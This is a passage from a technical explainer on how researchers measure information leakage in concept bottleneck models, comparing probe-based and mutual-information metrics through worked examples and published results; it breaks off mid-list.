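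How large a block can be depends partly on human psychology. Marconato and colleagues say the concepts in a block must be "semantically compatible", and give "nose shape" and "sky color" as a pair that would be confusing to mix. They suggest user studies to check whether people can follow a given relation, and acknowledge that existing alignment metrics don't suit blocks of factors.

### Concepts that affect each other

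The theorem assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, but this isn't true of many concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature.

Suppose half of the pieces are hot. Of the hot pieces, 90% look red, and paint makes 10% of the cold ones look red too. A colour score that copies the true colour exactly carries 0.53 bits of information about temperature, the same amount as the true colour, so there is no observational leakage.

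The interventional measure gives the opposite result. Heating or cooling the pieces at random changes their colours, and the colour score changes with them. Applying Λ with "hot" as the label therefore gives 0.53 bits of leakage, although the colour score contains only the colour. Alignment holds here, since the score doesn't respond to temperature when the colour stays fixed. The problem is Λ, which isn't suited to concepts that affect each other.

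Marconato and colleagues handle this case by changing what they require of the representation. When a person changes only the temperature, the temperature and colour variables should both change, as the real properties do. When the person sets both properties, the colour variable should depend only on the chosen colour. If someone repaints each piece after heating it, a colour variable without leakage would therefore stop varying with temperature, while one that also encodes temperature still would vary.

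When someone edits one concept's score in an aligned model, the scores of related concepts don't necessarily change. If someone changes a metal's temperature score in a concept bottleneck model, the colour score stays the same unless the model also represents the effect of temperature on colour. The resulting combination of scores may be rare in real metal, even though each score is aligned with its own concept.

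### Shared noise

Two scores can also vary together because the same disturbance affects both. Blur, for example, makes an encoder less certain about many concepts at once, which breaks the rule that each variable's noise must be independent.

Suppose half of all photographs are blurred at random, and two independent concepts are each present half the time. In sharp photographs, the encoder gives each concept a score of 0.99 if it is present and 0.01 if it is absent. In blurred ones, the scores are 0.80 and 0.20. Each score reveals whether the photograph is blurred, so the two scores share 1 bit of information. The true concepts share none, so the inter-concept leakage between the two scores is 1 bit.

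But neither score contains information about the other concept. A score of 0.80 for "tail" means that the photograph is blurred and the animal has a tail, but it doesn't indicate whether the animal has fur. Comparing each score with the true value of the other concept, as Espinosa Zarlenga does, therefore shows no leakage.

Strict alignment fails in this example, whether we count blur as a factor or as shared noise. Information about blur doesn't help predict a label unrelated to blur, so Λ is zero for such labels. If blurred photographs were more common for one label than the other, both scores would help predict the label, as the tail score did when cats and dogs faced the camera at different rates. Comparing only photographs with the same amount of blur would show whether the scores had anything else in common.

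## How is leakage measured with predictors?

Many tests for leakage train a new predictor, called a probe, on a model's concept scores. If the probe predicts the label or another concept better than the true concept values would allow, the scores carry extra information. The tests differ in what the probe predicts and in the baseline. In every test, success on new data shows that the information is there, but it may still be there if the probe fails.

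### The irrelevant-concept test

The simplest test uses concepts that give no information about the label:

1. Choose a label and some concepts that can't help predict it, for example because no image contains them.
2. Train the encoder on these concepts, then freeze it.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the encoder's scores.
4. Compare the probe's accuracy on new images with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

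Mahinpei and colleagues did this when they predicted whether a digit was odd or even from its scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The test's main strength is its exactly known baseline, which is rare among leakage tests.

The test's main weakness is that few real concepts are irrelevant to the label. In the earlier collection by two photographers, for example, a perfect size score would predict the background 18 percentage points better than chance without leaking anything. The test also reveals little about a model whose concepts do matter for its task, since that model gains less from using other information. And if the probe fails to predict one label, the scores may still leak information about another.

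### Surplus accuracy

When concepts are related to the label, the baseline has to include what they legitimately reveal. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

surplus accuracy = max(A_model − A_best, 0).

A_model is the model's label accuracy with its predicted concepts. A_best is the highest accuracy possible with the true concepts, achieved by choosing the most probable label for each combination of concept values. This measure is adapted from Λ, although Λ's baseline ignores the concepts. In the fur-and-tail example, the model classifies every animal correctly and the best predictor from true concepts is right half the time, so the surplus, A_model − A_best, is 50 percentage points.

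A surplus of zero is weak evidence that a model doesn't leak. If the true concepts determine the label, A_best is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much its scores leak. Wrong concept predictions can also hide leakage. If they lower label accuracy by 10 points and leaked information raises it by 10, the surplus is zero. Finally, extra information raises accuracy only if it changes which label is most probable. In the earlier example of size and brightness, the exact size score carried more information about the background than the "large" annotation did, but guesses based on either were equally accurate.

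Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately beat the best predictor from true concepts.

### Why the baseline is an estimate

A_best is easy to calculate for an invented dataset. For real data, we would need the probability of each label for every combination of concepts. The bird dataset has only 11,788 photographs, but its 112 binary concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Researchers therefore train a predictor on the true concepts and use its accuracy to estimate A_best.

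If this predictor is too weak, the surplus overestimates leakage. In the earlier example, where class A means having exactly one of horns or stripes, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, the baseline accuracy is 75%, and a neural network that classified every combination correctly from perfectly clean concepts would appear to have 25 points of leakage.

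In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated the baseline for the bird photographs. They trained a linear model, a neural network and a set of decision trees on each photograph's own annotations. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the species. A concept embedding model trained on the same kind of annotations reached 67.5%, which would be a surplus of 30 points.

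They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because a single person annotated each photograph and made mistakes. An encoder may recognise a wing colour that the annotator got wrong, or detect how bright the colour is, which a yes-or-no annotation can't record. Some of the 30 points could therefore come from better information about the named concepts.

The usual species-level annotations create the opposite problem. Each species has a unique list of concepts, so a lookup table can identify every species from the true concepts. This makes A_best 100% and the surplus always zero. The two kinds of annotation agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, but switching to species-level annotations reduces the apparent surplus from 30 points to zero.

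### Comparing probes with each other

Saralajew and colleagues also used comparisons that don't need true concepts. They trained linear probes to predict the species from a model's concept scores, from the same scores converted to 0 or 1, and from the full vectors of the concept embedding model.

| Annotations | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on 0/1 scores | Probe on vectors |
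|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per photograph | Concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Per photograph | Concept bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Per species | Concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Per species | Concept bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

With annotations for each photograph, the concept embedding model predicted species 15 points more accurately than the probe on its scores. The probe on its vectors closed this gap, so the vectors contained the species information that the scores lacked.

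Small gaps are harder to interpret. An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts labels only from its concept scores, but with species-level annotations it still beat the probe by 3.6 points. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because the model's label predictor was trained jointly with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards.

A small loss from converting scores to 0 or 1 doesn't rule out leakage either. With species-level annotations, the conversion lowered the accuracy of the concept embedding model's probe by only 0.1 points. But the probe could already identify 69.5% of the species from the 0/1 scores, so the soft scores had little to add.

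### The LEAK score

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends the irrelevant-concept test to a whole bottleneck. Its score, LEAK, starts with the concepts least related to the label and adds the others one at a time:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. For each ℓ from 1 to k, train one linear classifier to predict the label from the first ℓ true concepts and another to predict it from the first ℓ predicted concepts.
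3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's to get gap_ℓ. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found).
4. Set negative gaps to zero and combine them:

LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k × Z), where Z = 1 − (1/k) Σ F1_true(ℓ).

The denominator is how far the true-concept classifiers fall short of a perfect F1 in total, so LEAK is the share of this shortfall that the predicted concepts recover. Suppose there are two concepts. The true concepts give an F1 of 0.5 with one concept and 0.8 with both, and the predicted concepts give 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps between predicted and true concepts are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3. The shortfall is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so LEAK is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

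The classifiers are linear, so LEAK can miss information encoded in other ways. For example, the earlier fur score was 0.90 for every cat and 0.85 or 0.95 for every dog. A linear classifier can apply only one cut-off to this score, so it gets at most 75% of the animals right. The paper acknowledges that LEAK can even be zero when one concept's score encodes another non-linearly.

### Results for concepts annotated by foundation models

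The paper used LEAK to compare human annotations with annotations from foundation models, large pretrained models that can match images with text. It tested five kinds of bottleneck model:

- **Standard:** a concept bottleneck model trained on human annotations.
- **Naive:** the same approach, but with yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a model that answers questions about images.
- **LaBo:** a model that uses similarity scores between images and concept names, computed by CLIP, as its concepts.
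- **Label-free:** a model trained to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores.
- **VLG-CBM:** a model trained on the concepts that an object detector, Grounding DINO, finds in each image.

The labels were whether an image of simple shapes contained a red pill, the gender of a celebrity, and the species of a bird.

| Model | LEAK on shapes | LEAK on faces | LEAK on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
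| Naive | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Foundation-model annotations didn't always increase leakage. VLG-CBM had low measured leakage on shapes, but its label predictions were almost random, and its scores contained little information about the label from any source. The low result therefore doesn't show that its concepts were good.

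A high LEAK result is ambiguous too. When the researchers compared CLIP's annotations of the shapes with the true concepts, precision was 32% and recall 30%. A score named "red object" may therefore never have measured redness, and LEAK can't distinguish this from a score that measures redness well but also carries other information. The naive model's 0.99 on faces has another possible cause. The prompt told LLaVA-Phi3 the image's class, which was the person's gender, before asking about each concept, and this may have influenced the annotations.

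On faces, every model's concept scores gave better predictions than the true concepts, even when the classifiers received all 39 concepts, so the scores contained information from outside the concept set. The standard model and LaBo had almost the same total LEAK, but the individual gaps show that LaBo's leakage was spread thinly over all its concepts, while the standard model's came mostly from a few, such as "big lips" and "bald".

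The low results on birds may reflect a strong baseline. If the annotations were the usual species-level ones, the true concepts could identify every species once enough of them were included. The gaps would then be zero or negative, and LEAK counts negative gaps as zero.

### The oracle impurity score

Surplus accuracy and LEAK are based on predicting the label, but detecting inter-concept leakage requires a probe that predicts other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues used such a probe on independent concepts, for which the baseline AUC is 0.5. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) used the oracle impurity score (OIS) to extend this method to correlated concepts.

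They train a small neural network for each pair of concepts i and j, to predict the true value of concept j from the representation of concept i. The AUCs form a k × k table, π(Ĉ, C). They build a second table, π(C, C), in the same way from the true concepts, which captures their natural correlations. The score is

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(Ĉ, C) − π(C, C)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0, when the tables are identical, to 1.

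In this example, the concepts C1 and C2 are independent. Score 1 is the earlier four-value score, which reveals both concepts completely, and score 2 reveals only C2.

| Input | AUC for C1 | AUC for C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True C1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True C2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The tables differ only in how well the first input predicts C2, and the difference is 0.5. OIS is therefore (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5.

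OIS also counts missing information as impurity. Suppose two noisy scores each predict their own concept with an AUC of 0.7 and give no information about the other concept. Nothing leaks, but each AUC is 0.3 below the 1.0 that the true concept would get, so OIS is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, almost as high as in the leaky example.

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) found this problem in models that judge lung nodules from six concepts. Between 54% and 60% of the squared OIS came from how poorly each representation predicted its own concept. They proposed measuring the excess instead, which is the average AUC for predicting other concepts from each representation, minus the same average when predicting from the true concepts. In the two examples above, the excess is 0.25 for the leaky scores and 0 for the noisy ones. When they gave each concept its own part of the network,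 the excess fell by 0.024, while OIS barely changed (0.349 against 0.347). But because the excess is an average, missing information between one pair of concepts can cancel out leakage between another.

OIS can't detect extra information that is unrelated to every annotated concept. It also can't be computed for the fur-and-tail example, because AUC requires some animals without the concept. OIS values from different papers may not be comparable, because the paper that introduced LEAK calculates its "OIS" from a random forest's feature importances instead of AUCs.

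### The niche impurity score

Several representations together may reveal a concept that none of them reveals alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) to detect this. For each concept, they set aside the "niche", meaning all representations whose absolute correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold β. They then use a neural network to predict the concept from the remaining representations. NIS is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance, and 1 means the remaining representations predict every concept perfectly.

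In the two-concept example, score 1 has a correlation of only 0.01 with C2, so it is outside C2's niche at almost every threshold, but it predicts C2 with an AUC of 1. Only score 2 is outside C1's niche, and it predicts C1 with an AUC of 0.5. NIS is the average of the two AUCs, about 0.75.

Inaccurate concept predictions can raise NIS without leakage. Suppose a model predicts two independent, balanced concepts as 0 or 1, with random errors in 20% of cases. Each prediction has a correlation of 0.6 with its own concept. Once β exceeds 0.6, the prediction falls outside that concept's niche, and the network uses it to predict the concept with an AUC of 0.8. NIS is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, although neither prediction carries information about the other concept.

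NIS also doesn't subtract the natural correlations between concepts, so a pure representation of correlated concepts can score above 0.5. Parisini and colleagues found that in some models NIS fell as leakage rose. Both impurity scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Neither score measures which part of an image the encoder uses. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the scores couldn't distinguish models that relied heavily on the wrong parts of the image from models that didn't.

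### Predictor capacity

A probe can find only the patterns it can learn. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their leakage measures on 3,000 artificial examples with five correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept's score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so that every score revealed all five concepts.

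OIS was 0.05 for the pure scores and 0.23 for the impure ones, a clear difference that several older disentanglement measures barely detected or missed. But 0.23 greatly understates the leakage. With the correlations in this experiment, a true concept predicts each of the others with an AUC of about 0.58, while an impure score allows an AUC of 1, so probes that separated the bands perfectly would give an OIS of about 0.75. The bands were only 0.003 wide, and the probes, with 32 hidden units each, probably couldn't separate most of them.

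Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested larger probes on two trained models and found that OIS was nearly constant from 32 hidden units upwards. A stable result doesn't guarantee that the probe has found everything, since the trained models may have stored extra information in a simpler form than the 16 bands.

### Sample size

With little training data, a probe may miss leaked information, which makes leakage look smaller. The predictor that estimates the true-concept baseline may also learn too little, which makes leakage look larger.

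Random error from a small test set raises OIS even when nothing leaks. Suppose a model has many independent concepts, each present half the time, and its scores are pure. The AUC for predicting one concept from another's score should be 0.5, but with 200 test examples it will typically be off by about 0.04. OIS squares these errors, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and OIS comes out at about 0.08. With 20,000 test examples, it would be about 0.008. This may be one reason the pure scores in the five-concept experiment had an OIS of 0.05 instead of 0.

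OIS also needs many probes. For the 112 bird concepts, it requires 12,544 for the learned representations and another 12,544 for the true concepts.

### Class balance

The same leak can look large or nonexistent depending on how common the label is. Suppose the true concepts give no information about a label, but a leaky score flags 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones. Each cell gives the leaky score's result, followed by the baseline.

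| Measure | Half of examples positive | One in ten positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (baseline: most common label) | 90%, against 50% | 90%, against 90% |
| F1 (baseline: always "positive") | 0.90, against 0.67 | 0.64, against 0.18 |
| AUC (baseline: random ranking) | 0.90, against 0.50 | 0.90, against 0.50 |

Surplus accuracy falls from 40 percentage points to zero, while the gap in F1 doubles from 0.23 to 0.46. The F1 gap also depends on what the baseline classifier predicts when it has no useful information. With one positive in ten, a classifier that always predicts "negative" has an F1 of 0, which would widen the gap to 0.64. AUC doesn't change, because it compares positive examples with negative ones regardless of how common each is. The information in the score falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21 but, unlike surplus accuracy, never falls to zero.

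## How is leakage measured with mutual information?

Unlike surplus accuracy, mutual information can detect leakage that doesn't change which label is most probable. Parisini and colleagues used it to define two measures, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL). Both are easy to calculate for an invented example, where we know every probability. With real data, researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample, and some estimators miss leakage that others detect.

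### The concepts-task leakage score

For concept i, the score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y),

where ĉᵢ is the learned score, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the label. The difference between the two amounts of information is task leakage in bits, as defined earlier.

A score can't carry more information about a label than the label's entropy, H(y), so dividing by H(y) keeps CTL between 0 and 1. It also puts different tasks on the same scale. One leaked bit determines a balanced yes-or-no label, which gives a CTL of 1. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes 7.64 bits, so one leaked bit gives a CTL of only 0.13.

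The difference is negative when a score carries less information about the label than the true concept does. The maximum sets it to zero, because it reflects an inaccurate score rather than negative leakage. CTL is therefore 0 for the earlier "pointed ears" score, even though that score encodes only coat colour.

CTL is high, for example, when C1 has the four-value score that also reveals C2, the score for C2 copies C2 exactly, and the label equals C2.

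| | Concept C1 | Concept C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label in the score | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the label in the true concept | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| CTL | 1 | 0 |

Both scores determine the label, but only C2 is supposed to.

CTL also counts finer detail about a concept's own factor as leakage. CTL is 0.62 for the earlier size score and the label "very large".

### The interconcept leakage score

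ICL also subtracts a baseline, which is the information that the true concepts share. Parisini and colleagues define it for concepts i and j as

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ))).

The first fraction is the mutual information between the two scores, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. It is 0 when the scores are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The second fraction is the same quantity for the true concepts.

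In the example above, the score for C1 has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits, while the score for C2 has an entropy of 1 bit. The scores share 1 bit of information and the true concepts share none, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It is below 1 because the score for C1 determines the score for C2 but not the other way round. ICL is symmetric, so it doesn't show which score leaks.

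ICL can also be high when neither score contains the other concept. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, the two scores share 1 bit and each has an entropy of 2 bits, so their ICL is 0.5.

Moreau and colleagues present a slightly different formula as the same measure. They subtract first and then divide by the entropies of the scores:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)).

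When the true concepts are independent, the baseline is zero and the formulas agree. Otherwise they can differ. In the earlier collection, where the fur and tail annotations share 0.28 bits, suppose the tail score copies the tail annotation and both annotations can be recovered from the fur score. The original formula then gives 0.48, and the version with a single denominator gives 0.55.

The gap widens if the fur score contains a lot of irrelevant detail. If the score also encoded which of 4,096 equally common background shades the photograph had, its entropy would rise by 12 bits. The original formula would then give 0 and the other version 0.19, although the fur score would still reveal the tail with certainty.

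Most concept scores are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous score depends on how finely we record it. Each extra decimal place adds at most 3.3 bits, so ICL values from different papers are comparable only if the papers calculate entropy the same way. CTL doesn't have this problem because it divides by the entropy of a label with a fixed set of classes.

### Averages over concepts

Researchers score a whole model by averaging CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts. In the two-concept example, the average CTL is 0.5 and the only ICL is 0.71. Adding 98 independent concepts that score 0 on both measures would lower the average CTL to 0.01 and the average ICL, now taken over 4,950 pairs, to 0.00014. The averages can therefore be low even when one concept reveals the label completely, so the highest individual values are worth checking too.

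### Conditioning on the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues measure the information about the label that remains in the scores once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here ĉ stands for all the scores together, and c for all the true concepts together. CTL compares two totals for each concept separately. These choices lead to different results in four simple cases.

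| Case | CTL | Conditional measure |
|---|---|---|
| The four-value score for C1, with C2 also annotated and equal to the label | 1 for C1 | 0 bits |
| The same score, with C1 as the only concept | 1 | 1 bit |
| A "pointed ears" score that encodes coat colour | 0 | 0.15 bits |
| Two scores that reveal the label only in combination | 0 for both | 1 bit |

In the first case, the true concepts determine the label, so the conditional measure is zero for every model, and so is surplus accuracy. CTL still detects that the score for C1 contains information it shouldn't.

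The conditional measure does better on coat colour because it checks whether the score adds to the true concept, not whether it carries more in total. (The figure of 0.15 assumes that ears and coat colour are unrelated within each species, and that coat colour indicates the right species 85% of the time for both.)

In the last case, the two scores hold independent coin flips, and the label is whether the flips differ. Neither flip alone carries information about the label, so both CTL values are zero, even though the two flips together determine the label. The example assumes that the true concepts are unrelated to the label.

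Makonnen and colleagues report leakage as a raw amount of information, which has no fixed upper limit across tasks. They suggest dividing it by I(x; y | c), the information about the label that the input x contains beyond the true concepts, to get the share of this information that leaked. This would require another model to estimate H(y | x, c), and the divisor would be zero for a complete concept set.

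### Estimating the conditional measure with classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. For each test example, they take the negative logarithm of the probability each classifier assigns to the correct label. Each classifier's average estimates one of the entropies, and the difference between the averages estimates the leakage.

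For example, suppose there are two equally common labels. The first classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 every time, and the second gives it 0.9. The averages are 1 bit and 0.15 bits, so the estimate is 0.85 bits.

A poorly trained classifier gives too high an estimate of entropy. A weak baseline therefore inflates the leakage estimate, as it does with surplus accuracy. A weak classifier on the scores lowers the estimate and can even make it negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

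Overconfidence has a similar effect. A classifier that is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has an average log loss of 1.34 bits. With two equally common labels, this is worse than giving each label a probability of 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit. If the classifier gave the same answers a probability of 0.80, its average loss would be 0.72 bits. Makonnen and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by one number to correct its confidence without changing its answers.

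### Tests with controlled leakage

Real datasets don't come with a known amount of leakage, so Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial examples in four steps:

1. Draw d features from a normal distribution.
2. Mix the first b features at random to get a probability for each concept, then draw each true concept as 0 or 1.
3. Build each concept score from the same mixture plus a random mixture of the other d − b features, which is the leak.
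4. Calculate the probabilities of five labels from the true concepts and the leak, using a neural network with random weights, and draw a label.

Raising b moves features out of the leak and into the concepts, so the leakage estimate should fall. The researchers tried 30 values of b in each of 24 settings, averaging five runs each time. The settings combined two noise levels, three dataset sizes from 500 to 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, and 50 or 200 concepts.

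The estimates fell as b rose in nearly every setting, and they were steadier with more data and less noise. This confirms that the measure can rank models from more to less leaky, but not that any estimate is accurate, because the test compared the estimates with the expected trend rather than with a true value in bits.

Results depended heavily on the classifier:

- **XGBoost**, which builds many small decision trees that correct each other's errors, gave the clearest trend and few negative estimates.
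- **A neural network with one hidden layer** worked reasonably well with little noise, but was more erratic in harder settings and sometimes gave negative estimates.
- **A random forest**, which averages many separately trained decision trees, often gave negative estimates, and its results barely changed with the amount of leakage.

Makonnen and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise and the limits of the estimator. They suggest replacing the two classifiers with a single one, so that the estimate of H(y | ĉ, c) can't exceed that of H(y | c).

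They also found that the measure followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. The design may explain part of this, because b had to lie between k and d − k, where k is the number of concepts and d is the number of features. With 200 concepts and 500 features, b could vary only from 200 to 300, so the leak changed little and noise could easily hide the trend. With 2,500 features, b could vary from 200 to 2,300.

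A formula produced the scores in all these tests, but a preliminary experiment used scores from jointly trained soft models, with 10,000 artificial examples and 1,000 features. Estimated leakage fell as λ, the weight on concept errors, increased. This is encouraging because stronger concept supervision should reduce leakage, but the paper doesn't test the measure on real data.

### Estimating information from continuous scores

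Computing CTL and ICL requires the mutual information between a single score and a label, or between two scores. There are three common ways to estimate it.

**Binning** divides the range of a score into intervals, counts how often each label occurs in each interval, and applies the formula for mutual information to these frequencies. The result depends on the width of the intervals.

**Kernel density estimation** places a narrow bell curve on every observed score and adds the curves to get a smooth distribution. Moreau and colleagues do this once for each label and once for all examples, then average log[p̂(score | label) / p̂(score)] over the examples. They chose this method to reduce leakage during training. A small change to a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so binning can't be used to determine which way to adjust it. The width of their curves is 1.06 × s × N^(−1/5), where s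 is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of examples.

**Nearest-neighbour estimation** avoids a fixed width. Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, with three nearest neighbours and five repeats. To compare two scores, we plot one against the other and, for each example, find the distance to its third nearest neighbour. We then count how many other examples lie within that distance on the first score alone (n₁) and on the second score alone (n₂). When the scores are unrelated, many examples are close on one score but far apart on the other, so the counts are large. The estimate is

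Î = ψ(3) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing Î by ln 2 converts it to bits.

A common variant for labels finds the third nearest example with the same label and counts all examples at least that close. If many of them have other labels, the score carries little information about the label.

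The choice of method decides whether the leak in the four-value score is visible at all. With 20,000 examples, the score for C1 would give these estimates of its information about C2:

| Method | Estimate | CTL for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal bins | 0 bits | 0 |
| Bins 0.005 wide | 1 bit | 1 |
| Kernel density, with the width rule above | 0.007 bits | 0.007 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 1 bit | 1 |

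Ten bins put 0.98 and 0.99 in the same interval. The rule for kernel width depends on the score's overall spread, which is large because "present" and "absent" are almost 1 apart. The rule gives a width of 0.07, seven times the gap that encodes C2. The nearest-neighbour method detects the leak because each score has thousands of examples at or next to it, all with the same value of C2.

The low estimates may be closer to what a trained model can exploit, since a gap of 0.01 is hard for a label predictor to use. But a low-resolution method can't show that the information is absent.

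### Bias in small samples

Binning overestimates mutual information in small samples because chance patterns look like information. For two independent variables with r and s bins, the overestimate is about (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of examples. With ten bins for each score, this is about 0.3 bits for 200 examples and 0.003 bits for 20,000.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the error. The bias for two binary concepts with 200 examples is only 0.004 bits, while two perfectly clean but continuous scores would appear to share about 0.3 bits too much. The problem is smaller for Moreau and colleagues because their concept annotations are continuous similarity scores. The true and predicted concepts are then both continuous, so more of the bias cancels.

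Setting negative differences to zero creates another upward bias. Suppose an estimator is right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. If nothing leaks, about half the differences are negative and become zero, while the positive ones stay. The average over many concepts is then 0.02 instead of 0. Small leakage scores are therefore hard to interpret without an estimate for a model known not to leak.

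### Embeddings

Mutual information is much harder to estimate when a concept's representation is a vector. Dividing each of 16 numbers into just two bins creates 65,536 cells, most of which would be empty with a dataset of normal size. An example's nearest neighbours are also no longer close to it. If 20,000 examples are spread evenly through a 16-dimensional cube, a smaller cube has to cover about 58% of the range in every dimension to contain three of them, compared with 0.015% of the range in one dimension.

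The resulting bias depends on the number of dimensions. The true concept is a single number and an embedding is a vector, so estimates of the information in each would have different biases. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't subtract the first estimate from the second. Comparing two vectors with the same number of dimensions, such as the "present" and "absent" vectors of a concept embedding model, reduces this problem, but the biases can still differ if the vectors' values have different distributions.

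Makonnen and colleagues use classifiers that accept vectors, so the conditional measure applies unchanged to embeddings, though it has the usual limits of a probe.

### Stability of the published values

Few papers report enough training runs to show how much their leakage scores vary. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, gives CTL and ICL for four designs, each from a single run.

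| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The difference in CTL between the concept embedding and probabilistic models is only 0.01, and one run can't show whether it would persist. According to *Measuring What Matters*, ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. This explains its near-zero result, because scores that examine only the concept predictions can't detect label information that bypasses them.

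Moreau and colleagues report a CTL of 0.922 that looks wrong. It is for independently trained models using a larger pretrained network on AG News, a collection of news articles in four equally common categories. With a smaller pretrained network, CTL was only 0.028, although concept errors were almost identical and ICL was similar (0.005 with the smaller network and 0.004 with the larger). The average ranks in the same table count 0.922 as the worst CTL of the four models compared, so it isn't merely a misprint in one cell.

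A CTL of 0.922 would mean that, on average, a single concept score carries at least 92% of the label's entropy, enough to predict the category with at least 92% accuracy. The model reached only 86.2% using all its scores, and a network without a bottleneck reached 91.5%. An estimator failure is therefore more plausible than a leak of that size. Comparing a leakage score with the model's accuracy can expose such errors without a new experiment.

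### The contribution of irrelevant concepts

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). The paper describes leakage as a decision made without the support of relevant information, so its definition concerns how a model reaches its answer, whereas CTL and ICL concern what the model's scores contain.

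The two approaches can disagree about the same encoder. In the example where the label equals C2, one label predictor could use only the score for C2, while another could extract C2 from the tiny differences in the score for C1. CTL for C1 is 1 in both cases because the scores are the same. But the score for C1, a concept irrelevant to the label, contributes to the decision only in the second case.

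Schoen and colleagues used ICC to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and ways of reaching a decision. They report that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. This makes the reasons given for a prediction more sensible, but a relevant concept's score may still carry extra information. For example, retractable claws are a relevant concept for recognising cats, but a model's "claws" score could also encode the shape of the face.

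They call ICC the first metric that directly quantifies leakage in concept bottleneck models. That claim depends on how they define leakage, since the oracle impurity score had measured information about other concepts two years earlier.

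## Do leakage scores measure what they claim?

CTL and ICL predict fairly well which models get worse when people correct their concepts. The evidence comes from Parisini and colleagues, who proposed both scores, and covers only some kinds of model. The label predictor can ignore some of the information in a representation and can use information that the scores don't cover.

### The test against interventions

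To measure the damage from corrections, Parisini and colleagues compare two label predictors on the true concepts:

S_int = A_ref − A_own.

A_own is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor after someone replaces every predicted concept with its true value. A_ref is the accuracy of a similar label predictor trained on true concepts. If the model's own label predictor depends on extra information in the predicted concepts, replacing them removes that information and A_own falls below A_ref. With A_ref as the baseline, a model isn't penalised when the true concepts can't fully determine the label.

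They used five sources of data:

- **TabularToy:** tables of seven numbers with three concepts. The label is positive when at least two concepts are present.
- **dSprites:** images of simple white shapes, with five concepts and eight classes.
- **3dshapes:** images of coloured objects, with six concepts and twelve classes.
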